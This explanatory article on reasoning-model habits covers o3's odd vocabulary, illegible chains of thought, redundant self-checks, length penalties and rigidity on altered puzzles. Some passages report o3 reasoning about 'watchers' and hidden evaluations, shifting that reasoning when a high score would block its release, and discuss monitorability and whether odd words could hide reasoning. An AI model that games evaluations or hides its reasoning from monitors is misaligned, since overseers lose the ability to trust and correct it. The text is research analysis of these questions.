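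Other words in o3's reasoning are odd but have a meaning. In one transcript, "overshadows" clearly means "overrides". Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked o3's use of "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" during part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The words were rare at first but became more common, and more of the uses referred to whoever or whatever might be checking or grading the model's work. "Redwood", from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, became a loose term for almost anything to do with deception or testing. In five test scenarios, the model wrote it more often than "OpenAI".

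### The study of 14 models

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, looked for unreadable reasoning in 14 models. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent answers. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models was easier to read. Among models trained the same way, larger ones tended to produce less legible reasoning, and legibility fell as questions got harder. When Jose cut the reasoning off at a set level of illegibility, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggested that the unreadable parts were useful.

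The result for R1 has not held up. Jose had used R1 through an outside company's servers. nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT Illegibility Revisited*, ran the same code on the same 100 science questions, with three attempts at each, but used a different company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.28. None of the new responses scored above 5, whereas a fifth of the originals had scored 7 or more. R1 also gave more correct answers on the new servers (40.5% against 36.6%) and fewer wrong ones (28.8% against 40.3%). Some of the original "reasoning" was probably a malfunction caused by the first company setting the model up badly.

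Jose replied that the rerun was convincing and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, though the results for QwQ might be less affected. Jose also mentioned feedback that the grader, another language model, had given high illegibility scores to some reasoning that was readable but hard to follow. That matters for the finding about difficulty, because reasoning about hard questions is harder to follow even in good English. *What Counts as Illegible Reasoning?* (2026) describes similar trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and using a language model as the judge.

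The 53% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because cutting the reasoning short also removes any ordinary steps the model would have written after that point. In a different test, Jose sampled 100 responses to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness. In an informal follow-up with QwQ, less legible reasoning led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after controlling for length.

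### Where the words might come from

One explanation is accidental reinforcement. A phrase with no function can be reinforced when it appears in attempts that succeed for other reasons. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins in red socks and then always wears them. Meta's researchers reported a similar effect when training a coding model, in a passage quoted in the discussion of 1a3orn's essay. Gibberish usually lowered the reward, so it became rarer early in training. It could increase again later, once some attempts containing it had succeeded, especially on long software tasks.

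Another possibility is that the words carry compressed meaning that helps the model think better. Shifts like that of "watchers" might then be the beginning of a private language. 1a3orn predicts that such a language would have the same pattern of word frequencies as human languages, in which a few words are very common and most are rare. Strings like "illusions illusions" are hard to explain this way, since repeating a word is a poor way to save space.

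The words might also help without meaning anything. A model that is stuck can only write more text, whereas a person might go for a walk. 1a3orn suggests that a block of filler pushes a failed line of thought further back and makes room for a new one. In one passage, o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", and returns to the task. If this explanation is right, long blocks of odd words should appear where a model is stuck, and there should be fewer of them in models that can use tools to break the pattern.

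If o3 were using the words to hide its reasoning from people, they should be more common when it has something to hide. "Marinade" was slightly more common in answers to science questions, so 1a3orn thinks this explanation is unlikely.

Wording could also drift for no reason. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, show that outcome rewards allow this because the wording of a chain of thought affects the reward only through the answer. A model could write "marinade" for every "therefore" and lose no reward if it still reached the same answers. Sullivan and Koller prove that training on outcome rewards sets no upper limit on how far a model can drift from human language, while training on written examples does. They note that this proof does not show that outcome rewards cause drift.

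They also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can earn, but this result has little bearing on odd words because their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning. People sometimes answer wrongly, so a model that wrote flawless English and was never wrong would count as having drifted infinitely far.

Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on school mathematics, using either outcome rewards or worked examples. Other small models then tried to guess each answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. Reward training made the Llama and Gemma models' reasoning harder to follow than worked examples did, but made almost no difference for Qwen. Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems, compared with 8% for Llama and 3% for Gemma, so Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift accompanies the learning of new behaviour. Llama and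 Gemma models from separate reward-training runs also had more trouble following each other's reasoning, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction. That would explain why o3's vocabulary is so particular to OpenAI. However, the test does not distinguish strange words from skipped steps, which could also make answers harder to guess.

Two further explanations do not involve outcome rewards. The first is that later fine-tuning produced the words. A researcher involved in the work on o3 has reported informally that the endless repetitions were far rarer before safety training and seem to be directly caused by it. The evidence is a small number of released transcripts. If this explanation is right, outcome rewards produced shifted words such as "watchers", while a different kind of training produced most of the "disclaim" and "illusions" loops.

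The other is inheritance. A model that trains on an earlier model's reasoning may copy its vocabulary, whatever the words' original function. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage of GPT-5's reasoning, from an evaluation by the research group METR, that includes the line "Ear illusions." GPT-5 may have learned from o3's outputs, or both may descend from the same base model. Inheritance is plausible because base models pick up such cues from text, as Wang and colleagues' "Chicken" experiment showed. OpenAI and Apollo did not find the vocabulary in GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights OpenAI has released, so outsiders have no convenient model in which to study it.

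### Ignoring, removing and replacing the words

If the words meant something to o3, it might react when it read them. In an informal test, a forum user put "disclaim marinade disclaim illusions" in the middle of a request for o3 to invent a sudoku puzzle. The reasoning shown to the user didn't mention the words. When the user replaced them with random ones, such as "glitch quantum glitch syntax", o3 remarked that they seemed to be a stylistic choice. Someone else who tried the random words got only a passing remark about a "glitchy feel". There were few trials, and o3 may have commented on its own words in reasoning that users couldn't see, since OpenAI shows them only a summary. In another informal test, a user asked o3 to work out what a string of its odd words meant. It tried acrostics and ciphers, then fell into repeating the string.

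These tests are weak evidence against a private language, because a word can have a different effect in a prompt than in the model's own reasoning, just as the effect of "Okay" depended on its position in the response.

A better experiment would stop the model just after an odd passage, edit the passage in several copies of the text, and let the model continue from each. The explanations predict different results:

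| Explanation | Delete the words | Replace them with random words | Replace them with plain English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental reinforcement, drift or a side effect of fine-tuning | Little or no loss | Little or no loss | Little or no loss |
| Compressed meaning | Large loss | Large loss | Little loss, if the translation is right |
| A break from a failed line of thought | Some loss | Little loss | Little loss, if the length stays the same |

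Inheritance makes no prediction of its own, because a copied word could be useful or useless. The experiment also needs a comparison in which the researchers delete the same number of ordinary filler words, because any edit gives the model text unlike what it normally writes, which alone could lower its accuracy.

A related experiment shows that an entire chain of thought can have no effect on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut off a model's reasoning after each token and measured how likely the model was to give its original answer. If that answer is just as likely before the reasoning starts, the reasoning has no effect on it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle. The measured importance of the reasoning fell on 19 of them, and on 18 it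 ended close to zero. Where the reasoning ended up both unimportant and too vague for another model to use, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. The experiment shows that outcome rewards can leave useless text in place, but not that o3's reasoning is useless, because a small model could often solve these puzzles without reasoning.

Developers can also discourage odd language during training and measure the effect on performance. When DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, performance dropped slightly. If the language mixing were pure drift, discouraging it should not have hurt performance, so the mixing may have been of some use. However, the test covered switching between English and Chinese and did not examine words like "marinade".

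### Later models

Models still use odd wording, but it has changed. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Its system card, quoted in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports Apollo's finding that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, about 34 times the rate for GPT-5. Apollo found that these words often made sense in context, though they were more common when the reasoning had fallen into loops. Claude models have their own jargon. Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which, unlike "marinade", translates into plain English as "only owners can merge".

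The system card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, as The Stack notes in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* (2026), defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. This differs from readability, since a model can leave out such information while writing perfect English. Conversely, a comment on *OpenAI's Myopia Keeps Causing Alignment Problems* cites measurements in which o3, despite its odd words, was about as monitorable as its contemporary o4-mini.

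Comparing companies makes it hard to tell whether outcome rewards produce readable reasoning by default. Anthropic reportedly trained the reasoning of its earlier Claude models directly, and later models learned from that reasoning. OpenAI accidentally let graders see the chain of thought in some of its training, an error that Redwood Research reviewed in 2026.

### Habits or by-products?

The devaluation test requires a result that can lose its value, and nobody has identified one that "marinade" produces. The test therefore cannot show that writing the word is a habit. On present evidence, the repeated words are better described as by-products than as habits in the sense used in the rat experiments. They might still qualify under the theory that repetition alone creates habits, since each odd word seems to trigger the next. Even then, they would be poor evidence for the thesis, which is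 about strategies that training on outcome rewards has stored because they used to work.

"Watchers" is a better candidate, because thinking about who might check an answer can affect the reward. Such thinking depends on some facts in the prompt. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's scenarios, the model found out that a high score on a test would prevent its release, and its reasoning about being evaluated increased over training. That reasoning did not increase when a low score would prevent release instead.

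Another scenario comes closer to a devaluation test. The model filled in a survey that was supposed to be private, then had to give a review board a copy of its answers. It reasoned that the board could not check the copy against the original, which should have made further thought about checking pointless. But it went on to consider a "hidden evaluation" that might compare the two. As with the certified document, this could be habit or reasonable distrust. Distrust would have been justified, since the scenario was a test and the researchers were reading the answers.

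## Checking and overthinking

Reasoning models also check their own work. In a typical chain of thought, the model reaches an answer, writes something like "wait, let me double-check", repeats the calculation and gets the same answer. This may be a sensible precaution or a verification ritual, a routine check that hardly ever changes the answer.

### How often a check changes the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) analysed eight reasoning models, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. They collected 3,427 chains of thought from each model. To find the checks, they numbered the lines and had another language model mark every line that stated a possible final answer. This task required understanding what the question asked for, but not how to solve it. People who reviewed 426 of the marked answers agreed with 94%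 of them.

Kang and colleagues call the text between one marked answer and the next a reflection. Suppose the right answer is 15 and a chain of thought gives 12, 12, 15 and 15. The first reflection confirms a wrong answer, the second corrects it, and the third confirms the right answer.

More than 90% of the models' reflections after a first answer confirmed that answer. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models wrote between 16.8% and 47.8% of their tokens after the first answer, and this text raised their accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. They also reflected more on easier problems. On MATH-500 they reached a first answer early and then kept returning to it, while on the harder AIME problems they used more of their text to reach a first answer.

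Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, found a similar pattern in checks of intermediate results. Reflective steps often made up a third or more of a solution. In the model Qwen3-8B, about 40% to 58% of these steps rechecked an earlier result, and most of the others reconsidered the approach. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks found nothing wrong.

### What a confirming check is worth

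A low rate of correction is partly a sign of good first answers, because when an answer is already right, a check can only confirm it. What checks do when the first answer is wrong is more informative.

Suppose one first answer in five is wrong. If checks corrected every mistake, 20% of them would change the answer, and if they corrected only one mistake in twenty, 1% would. The observed rates are much closer to the second case. Small models that Kang and colleagues trained followed a wrong answer with a right one only about 4% to 6% of the time. These checks rarely change anything, both because the first answer is often already right and because they seldom correct mistakes.

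In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted reasoning steps into 17 kinds and found that most reflective steps only look back for errors. Steps that work out why something went wrong, or change the strategy as a result, were much rarer. In one example, a model found that its triangle had an area of 81, less than the 288 the problem gave for part of it. It traced the mismatch to coordinates from the code for drawing the figure, which used a different scale, and started again without them.

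After DeepSeek-R1 gave a first answer, further checking corrected only five wrong answers, and all five corrections were to formatting. The Qwen team's QwQ model corrected none of its wrong answers and replaced three right answers with wrong ones. Most checks largely repeated the original reasoning, so they were likely to repeat its mistakes.

Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct itself. They cut off the text after the first wrong answer and used instructions and examples to prompt the model to explain the failure, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The models corrected 43 of the 62 answers, so they could often fix errors that their usual checks had not. However, asking a model why its attempt failed also hints that the answer was wrong. The researchers used these prompts only on wrong answers, and the same prompts might lead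 a model to abandon a right one.

Chen and colleagues also found that a newer model, MiniMax-M2, monitored itself more effectively, so weak checking may be partly specific to early reasoning models.

### What happens without the checks

The checks are more than ritual, since removing them can lower accuracy. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to monitor Qwen3-8B's reasoning and end it at the first answer. This cut the number of tokens by 29.9%, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. They then added a classifier that predicted from the question alone whether checking was likely to help. If so, Qwen3-8B could continue to its third answer. Accuracy rose to 81.8%, with 24.5% fewer tokens than the full reasoning.

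Long and colleagues removed individual checks instead of everything after the first answer. Whenever a model began to recheck something, they inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking. Doing this every time shortened the reasoning of three models by 11% to 13% and lowered their average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points.

The researchers then tried to suppress only the unnecessary checks. They collected 10,000 earlier checks, each labeled by whether it had found an error. When a new check began, a program looked up the 30 that had started in the most similar contexts and suppressed the new one if more than 80% of them had been unnecessary. This kept at least 70% of the token savings. Accuracy rose by about half a point in two models and fell by 0.9 points in the third. The text just before a check therefore contains some information about whether the check will be useful,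 which the models' own checking does not fully use.

A model's probabilities also contain such information. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared reflections that merely affirmed earlier text with all others. The first word of an affirming reflection usually had a lower probability than the first word of other reflections. When the researchers let the model continue several times from the same point, it sometimes checked and sometimes moved on. Blocking the word "wait" wherever its probability was low shortened the output of five models by 8.4% to 18.7% and hardly affected accuracy, whereas inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule had done serious harm in the earlier experiment.

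This result counts against the idea that a finished calculation automatically triggers a check. The models were more likely to reflect where reflection did more than repeat what they had written. But a model that picks its words at random will often start a useless check even when the chance at each step is low. If it has a 20% chance of starting one after each of ten steps, it will start at least one in about 89% of solutions.

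Long and colleagues found that an inserted sentence was more effective at stopping a model's check if it firmly declared the result settled or directed the model to the next step. A bare "No need to check" could have the opposite effect. In one example, the model kept returning to "let me check" as the researchers kept inserting the phrase. Neither wording gives evidence that the result is right, so a model weighing evidence should treat them much alike. The difference suggests that wording partly controls when a check ends.

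This was not a devaluation test, though, because the right answer was still worth having and the model had no particular evidence that the inserted remark was true.

### How models learn to check

Kang and colleagues investigated why training produces so many checks if those checks correct so little, by training two small models on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B. They chose solutions that gave the right answer more than six times, cut them off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and had the original model finish them from there. This produced six training sets of 28 million tokens each, so the set with the longest solutions covered only about half as many problems as the set with the shortest.

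Models trained on solutions with six answers were on average 4.05 points more accurate than models trained on solutions with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. The models trained on six answers also wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per solution. Kang and colleagues suggest that long solutions are good training material because they approach the same problem in several ways. If so, a model that learns from them would improve its first attempts but also copy the checks, even though the checks contribute little when it uses them.

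Researchers varied the share of training solutions in which a reflection had fixed a mistake, from none to all of them. Raising the share did not make the trained models better at fixing their own mistakes, and their accuracy varied by at most 1.7 points.

These models learned by imitation, but reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues compared two published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. They found that training improved the reasoning before a check but barely changed the check itself. The accuracy of first answers rose by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the contribution from reflections grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

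### Overthinking depends on difficulty and price

Overthinking means spending more reasoning on a problem than its difficulty or stakes repay. Let $a(n)$ be the probability that the answer is right after $n$ tokens, $V$ the value of a right answer, and $c$ the cost of a token. Another $\Delta n$ tokens are worth writing if

$$V\,\big[a(n+\Delta n)-a(n)\big] > c\,\Delta n$$

The easier the question, the faster $a(n)$ rises. For "How much is 1+1?" it is close to 1 almost immediately, so further reasoning is wasteful even if it takes little compute. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, wrote more than a page in response to this question.

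Most cases are less clear, because extra reasoning helps a little. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, they saved 4,524 tokens per problem but lost 3.8 right answers per hundred problems. Letting the model continue used about 119,000 tokens for each additional right answer. That is worthwhile when a mistake would be serious, as in checking a drug dose, but not for a pub quiz question.

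The same calculation gives about 95,000 tokens per additional right answer on MATH-500 and 92,000 on AIME 2025. These figures are rough, because AIME has few problems and the small model used to detect answers sometimes makes mistakes. But they suggest that continued reasoning was about equally productive on easy and hard problems. Kang and colleagues take the higher rate of reflection on easy problems as a sign that models reflect in the wrong places. Measured by tokens per additional right answer, the mismatch is much smaller than that rate suggests.

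### When tokens are free

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward covered only correctness and format, so $c$ was zero, as with the unpenalized thoughts discussed earlier. Any check with even a slight chance of catching an error was worth making, because a useless check did not lower the reward. A model that learns to check everything under these conditions has responded correctly to its incentives. On this view, long reasoning is not evidence of a habit, and the fault lies with developers who now want short answers but never penalized length.

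This is a strong argument against treating frequent checking as proof of habit. But the rats' lever-pressing was also sensible at first, and it counted as a habit only because it continued after the food had lost its value. Knowing that a behaviour arose from sensible incentives does not tell us whether it would stop if those incentives changed.

The reply is also incomplete, because a reward with no length penalty permits long reasoning but does not require it. If a short solution and a long one are equally likely to be right, they have the same expected reward, so something else must explain why the model writes the long one.

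In *JudgeRLVR*, Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that had already learned from written chains of thought. Each copy trained for 250 steps. They rewarded the first in the usual way, for right final answers. For the first 145 steps, they rewarded the second for judging whether other solutions were right, then switched to the usual reward. They didn't penalize either copy for long responses.

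| | Average accuracy on five mathematics sets | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 22,600 tokens |
| Ordinary training | 76.1% | 23,400 tokens |
| Judging first, then ordinary training | 79.8% | 14,800 tokens |

The copy that had learned to judge first was more accurate and wrote 37% less. Learning to judge did not shorten solutions much by itself. On AIME 2024, a model trained only as a judge still averaged 22,400 tokens, compared with 12,900 for the model that then returned to ordinary training, which did not penalize length.

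The lack of a length penalty therefore cannot fully explain the other copy's long solutions. It had written almost as much before reinforcement learning began, so most of that length probably came from the chains of thought it had imitated. Arora and Zanette found that distilled models gave shorter answers to MATH and AIME problems after further reinforcement learning, even without a length penalty. They suggest that this happened because the models had previously learned only by imitation.

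### Charging for length

Arora and Zanette's main experiments did put a price on tokens. A wrong answer still earns nothing, and a right answer $y$ to question $x$ earns

$$r(x,y)=1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)-\mathrm{mean}(x)}{\mathrm{std}(x)}\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{mean}(x)$ and $\mathrm{std}(x)$ are the average and standard deviation of the lengths of the model's correct answers to that question. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the size of the length penalty.

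With $\alpha=0.2$, a right answer of average length gets a reward of 0.90. The reward is about 0.95 if the answer is one standard deviation shorter and about 0.85 if it is one standard deviation longer. Even an extremely long right answer gets at least 0.80, which is always more than a wrong one gets. If the shorter line of reasoning is right 80% of the time, the longer one is worth using only if it is right at least 89% of the time.

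Because the formula compares each answer with others to the same question, the penalty for an extra token depends on the question. Suppose that answer lengths have a standard deviation of 200 tokens for an easy problem and 4,000 for a hard one. Adding 200 tokens to an answer of average length lowers the reward by 0.046 on the easy problem but by only 0.0025 on the hard one.

Arora and Zanette trained two distilled models on 3,200 problems for 100 steps. With $\alpha=0.1$, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers on MATH-500 shrank from about 4,000 to 2,800 tokens, and its accuracy fell by 1%. With $\alpha=0.2$, its answers on AIME 2024 shrank from about 14,000 to 9,000 tokens, and its accuracy fell by 2%. Compared with training at $\alpha=0$, this penalty saved 77% of tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and 22% on AIME 2024. When asked for 1+1 again, a trained model used only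 a few tokens. The highest penalty they tried, $\alpha=0.4$, reduced accuracy more.

They had to leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. If every attempt in a group is right, and the rewards are spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1, then the shortest attempt is $\alpha/2$ above the mean, and the standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$. Dividing one by the other gives

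$$\frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}}=\sqrt{3}\approx 1.73$$

whatever the value of $\alpha$. A tiny price then pushes the model towards short answers as hard as a large one does. When Arora and Zanette included the division, length and accuracy both fell rapidly.

A length penalty does not single out useless checks, because every token in an attempt still gets the same credit. Liu, Shen and colleagues tested Arora and Zanette's smaller model on MATH-500 and found that about 6% of questions got longer answers after training with a small penalty. In one example, the trained model reached the right answer sooner than the original but then spent longer affirming it. When Liu and colleagues also suppressed affirming reflections in the training samples, the model's output fell to about half its original length.

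### Learning when to think

Another approach is to let a model skip its chain of thought altogether. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, first made a distilled 7-billion-parameter model answer with an empty thinking section. On the three easier levels of MATH-500, which grades its problems from 1 to 5, the model was about as accurate as when it thought first. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it when to skip thinking, with the advantage

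$$A(x,y)=R(x,y)-\bar R_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)+\delta\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{no thinking}]$$

Here $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar R_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model's average score on the question, and $\delta$ is a bonus for skipping thinking. With $\delta=0.05$, thinking is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points. The original model always thought first, so it would never have tried skipping on its own. The researchers therefore started half of the training attempts with thinking and half without.

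*Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) has the model choose between a short mode and a thinking mode with its first token. A right answer earns 1 in the short mode and somewhat less in the thinking mode, and a wrong answer earns −1. To avoid a collapse into one mode, as happened in the AdaThinking-E experiment, Fang and colleagues gave the mode token a separate weight so that the thousands of tokens after it did not outweigh it.

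Both teams started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Their figures for the original model differ because they tested it under different conditions.

| Method | Problems | Accuracy before and after | Tokens before and after | Share answered with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptThink | GSM8K | 79.0% → 83.1% | 978 → 480 | 13% |
| AdaptThink | MATH-500 | 80.6% → 82.0% | 4,887 → 1,782 | 23% |
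| AdaptThink | AIME 2024 | 29.4% → 31.0% | 12,073 → 6,679 | 60% |
| Thinkless | GSM8K | 83.5% → 84.2% | 1,919 → 624 | 13% |
| Thinkless | MATH-500 | 86.1% → 81.8% | 5,675 → 2,555 | 52% |
| Thinkless | AIME 2024 | 28.0% → 27.3% | 18,063 → 7,099 | 100% |

The models thought about a larger share of the problems as difficulty rose, and accuracy mostly held up. AdaptThink also produced another case of shorter reasoning without a loss of accuracy. After practising both modes, the model no longer thought about every problem, even with no bonus for skipping thinking ($\delta = 0$). It skipped thinking on 70% of GSM8K problems and 50% of MATH-500 problems, and it was more accurate on all three sets of problems than with any of the bonuses the researchers tried.

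Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, combine the choice of mode with a price on length. They first measure how often a reference model solves each training problem and how many tokens it uses. Let $s$ be 0.9 times its success rate, $\bar n$ its average length and $n$ the length of the new attempt. Leaving out tiny constants, the reward is

$$r=R\,(1+\delta\lambda)-s,\qquad \lambda=\begin{cases}e^{-s\,n/\bar n} & \text{with thinking}\\ 1 & \text{without thinking}\end{cases}$$

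If the reference model always solves a problem, a correct answer of average length receives 41% of the bonus, and one twice as long receives 17%. If the reference model solves the problem one time in ten, the figures are 91% and 84%. Long reasoning therefore reduces the bonus much more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Shim and colleagues compared the methods on the same tests, again using the 1.5-billion-parameter model. GSM-Plus consists of altered grade-school problems. The table also includes DeepScaleR-Preview, a reasoning model trained on the same problems without any of these methods for choosing when to think. Accuracy is pass@3.

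| Model | GSM-Plus | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.4%, 590 tokens | 46.0%, 14,195 tokens | 32.0%, 12,616 tokens |
| AdaptThink | 83.6%, 716 tokens | 44.7%, 5,806 tokens | 30.7%, 6,883 tokens |
| Thinkless | 85.8%, 1,799 tokens | 46.7%, 11,023 tokens | 33.3%, 11,056 tokens |
| When2Think | 85.7%, 1,052 tokens | 56.0%, 10,236 tokens | 40.0%, 9,549 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-Preview | 85.4%, 1,358 tokens | 58.0%, 8,473 tokens | 39.3%, 8,074 tokens |

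When2Think was the most accurate of the three adaptive methods on AIME, and it used far fewer tokens than the original model. But DeepScaleR-Preview was about as accurate and used even fewer tokens. When2Think's advantage over DeepScaleR-Preview was on the easier problems.

### A response to the case or another fixed rule?

Whether these models think depends on something in the individual problem that is related to its difficulty. The comparison between GSM8K and AIME is weak evidence of judgement, because the two sets differ in style as well as difficulty, and a model could simply recognise a competition problem. The five levels of MATH-500 are a better test, since the problems look more alike. When2Think's model used thinking on roughly 20% of the problems at level 1 and more than 70% at level 5. AdaptThink's models also used it more often as the level rose.

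However, they make this choice with the first token, before doing any work on the problem. At that point the model has only the question and what it learned in training about similar questions, so its estimate of whether thinking will help is a cached value. On the AIME problems, When2Think's model chose to think every time. The original model in Zhang and colleagues' tests got 14% of its AIME 2024 answers right without thinking, so a few of these problems were probably easy enough to answer directly. Always thinking about competition problems may still be a good default, since a wrong guess is worse than some unnecessary text.

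The model also caches a trade-off between accuracy and skipping thinking. When Zhang and colleagues raised $\delta$, the reward bonus for skipping thinking, from 0 to 0.1, the small model went from skipping it on 0.2% of its AIME attempts to skipping it on 83.5%, and its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 26.7%. The two changes almost exactly cancelled out in the training reward, since the bonuses added 0.083 per attempt and the lost accuracy subtracted 0.081. Training had fitted the model closely to the trade-off the developers set, but the same trade-off applies to a user who needs the right answer however long it takes and to one who wants a quick guess.

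The evaluations varied the problems but did not test for habit, which would require varying how much compute thinking takes or how much a wrong answer matters. An experimenter could keep the question fixed and change what the prompt says the answer is for, such as a rough figure for a conversation or a load limit for a bridge. If the model thought more often when the answer was for the bridge, its choice to think would depend on how much a correct answer matters. If its choice depended only on how hard the question looked, it would have replaced the rule "always think" with a better but still fixed rule.

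A choice made at the start also cannot account for what the model discovers while reasoning. In *DyCon*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) adjusted reasoning as it proceeded. They recorded a model's internal activity at the end of each step on 600 problems and fitted a linear formula to predict how much reasoning remained. The predictions were accurate on new problems. When the formula predicted that little reasoning remained, they made words such as "wait" less likely. With a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced token use by 27.5% on GSM8K and 16.2% on AIME 2024 without lowering accuracy on either.

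A model can therefore hold information about its progress and still continue with unnecessary reflections. Remaining length measures how much the model will write, including any pointless checks, though Tu and colleagues treat it as a measure of difficulty. Their formula may partly detect that another round of checking is coming, whether or not the problem needs it.

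## Familiar methods applied to changed problems

Using a familiar method on a problem that only looks familiar can make the answer wrong, whereas a pointless check wastes tokens but usually leaves the answer right. The strong reading of the thesis predicts such errors even when the prompt states what has changed, much as the water-jar students with the most practice often failed the problem that needed only one subtraction.

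To look for cached habits, researchers change a fact in a well-known problem so that the usual method no longer works. A wrong answer points to habit only if the model interprets the change correctly, can solve the changed problem and has no good reason to treat the change as a mistake. Otherwise, the model may lack the ability to solve the problem, or it may have treated the change as a typing error and answered the question the user seemed to mean.

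### The infertile rabbits

Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle starts with one newborn pair of rabbits. From its second month of life, each pair produces another pair every month. The number of pairs in month $n$ is therefore last month's number plus one new pair for every pair alive the month before that:

$$F_n=F_{n-1}+F_{n-2}$$

This gives 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) changed the puzzle by making the rabbits "permanently infertile". No pair breeds, so the last term disappears and there is one pair every month. A model without extended reasoning gave this answer. A reasoning model rejected the literal meaning as trivial, inferred that the rabbits must be temporarily infertile, and went back to the Fibonacci sequence. It is very unlikely that the model was correcting a typing error, because "permanently infertile" is not a phrase people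 would plausibly type by accident.

Jang and colleagues call this tendency reasoning rigidity. They wrote 80 altered puzzles based on ten classic ideas. In one, the solver must measure three gallons of water, and one of the jugs holds exactly three gallons. Four of the models they tested can answer with extended reasoning on or off:

| Model | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
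| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |

Three of the four networks solved far fewer of the puzzles with reasoning on than with it off, so lack of ability cannot explain the drop.

Misreading does not seem to explain it either, at least for the Qwen models. Jang and colleagues had another language model compare the first 15 paragraphs of each response with the correct solution, to check whether the response reflected the changed condition. Qwen3-32B's responses passed 96% of the time with reasoning on and 84% with reasoning off. But the test is lenient, because a response passes if any part of it resembles any step of the solution, and a long response has more chances to pass.

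The researchers also measured whether each paragraph was closer to the solution of the original problem or the changed one. Accuracy held up until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original's solution, then dropped sharply. In responses that ended in a wrong answer, this share grew as the reasoning went on. The models often started from the stated facts and then slid back into the familiar solution. This is a problem for the recomputation claim because writing the facts down was supposed to prevent it.

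But long reasoning does not always have this effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash did equally well in both modes. OpenAI's o4-mini improved from 26.5% to 38.5% on altered MATH-500 problems when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to high.

### Did the models distrust the question?

Reasoning models often suggested that an altered problem contained a typing error or a bad translation. Jang and colleagues therefore tried three versions of a hint on altered competition problems, telling Qwen3-32B that the problem had no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions as written.

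The best version raised accuracy on altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 42.7%, almost the same as with reasoning off (43.4%). On altered MATH-500 problems it raised accuracy from 30.6% to 40.5%, compared with 47.1% with reasoning off. It did not lower accuracy on the unaltered problems. These are large gains from a short statement that the text is correct, although Jang and colleagues emphasise that the rigidity persisted. Distrust of the prompt probably caused a good part of the errors, and that distrust is closer to a default than a habit because it changed in response to evidence.

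The errors that remain are hard to interpret, because some of the official answers are wrong. One problem asks for every real $x$ that satisfies

$$\frac{x^2+2x+1}{x^2-1}=2$$

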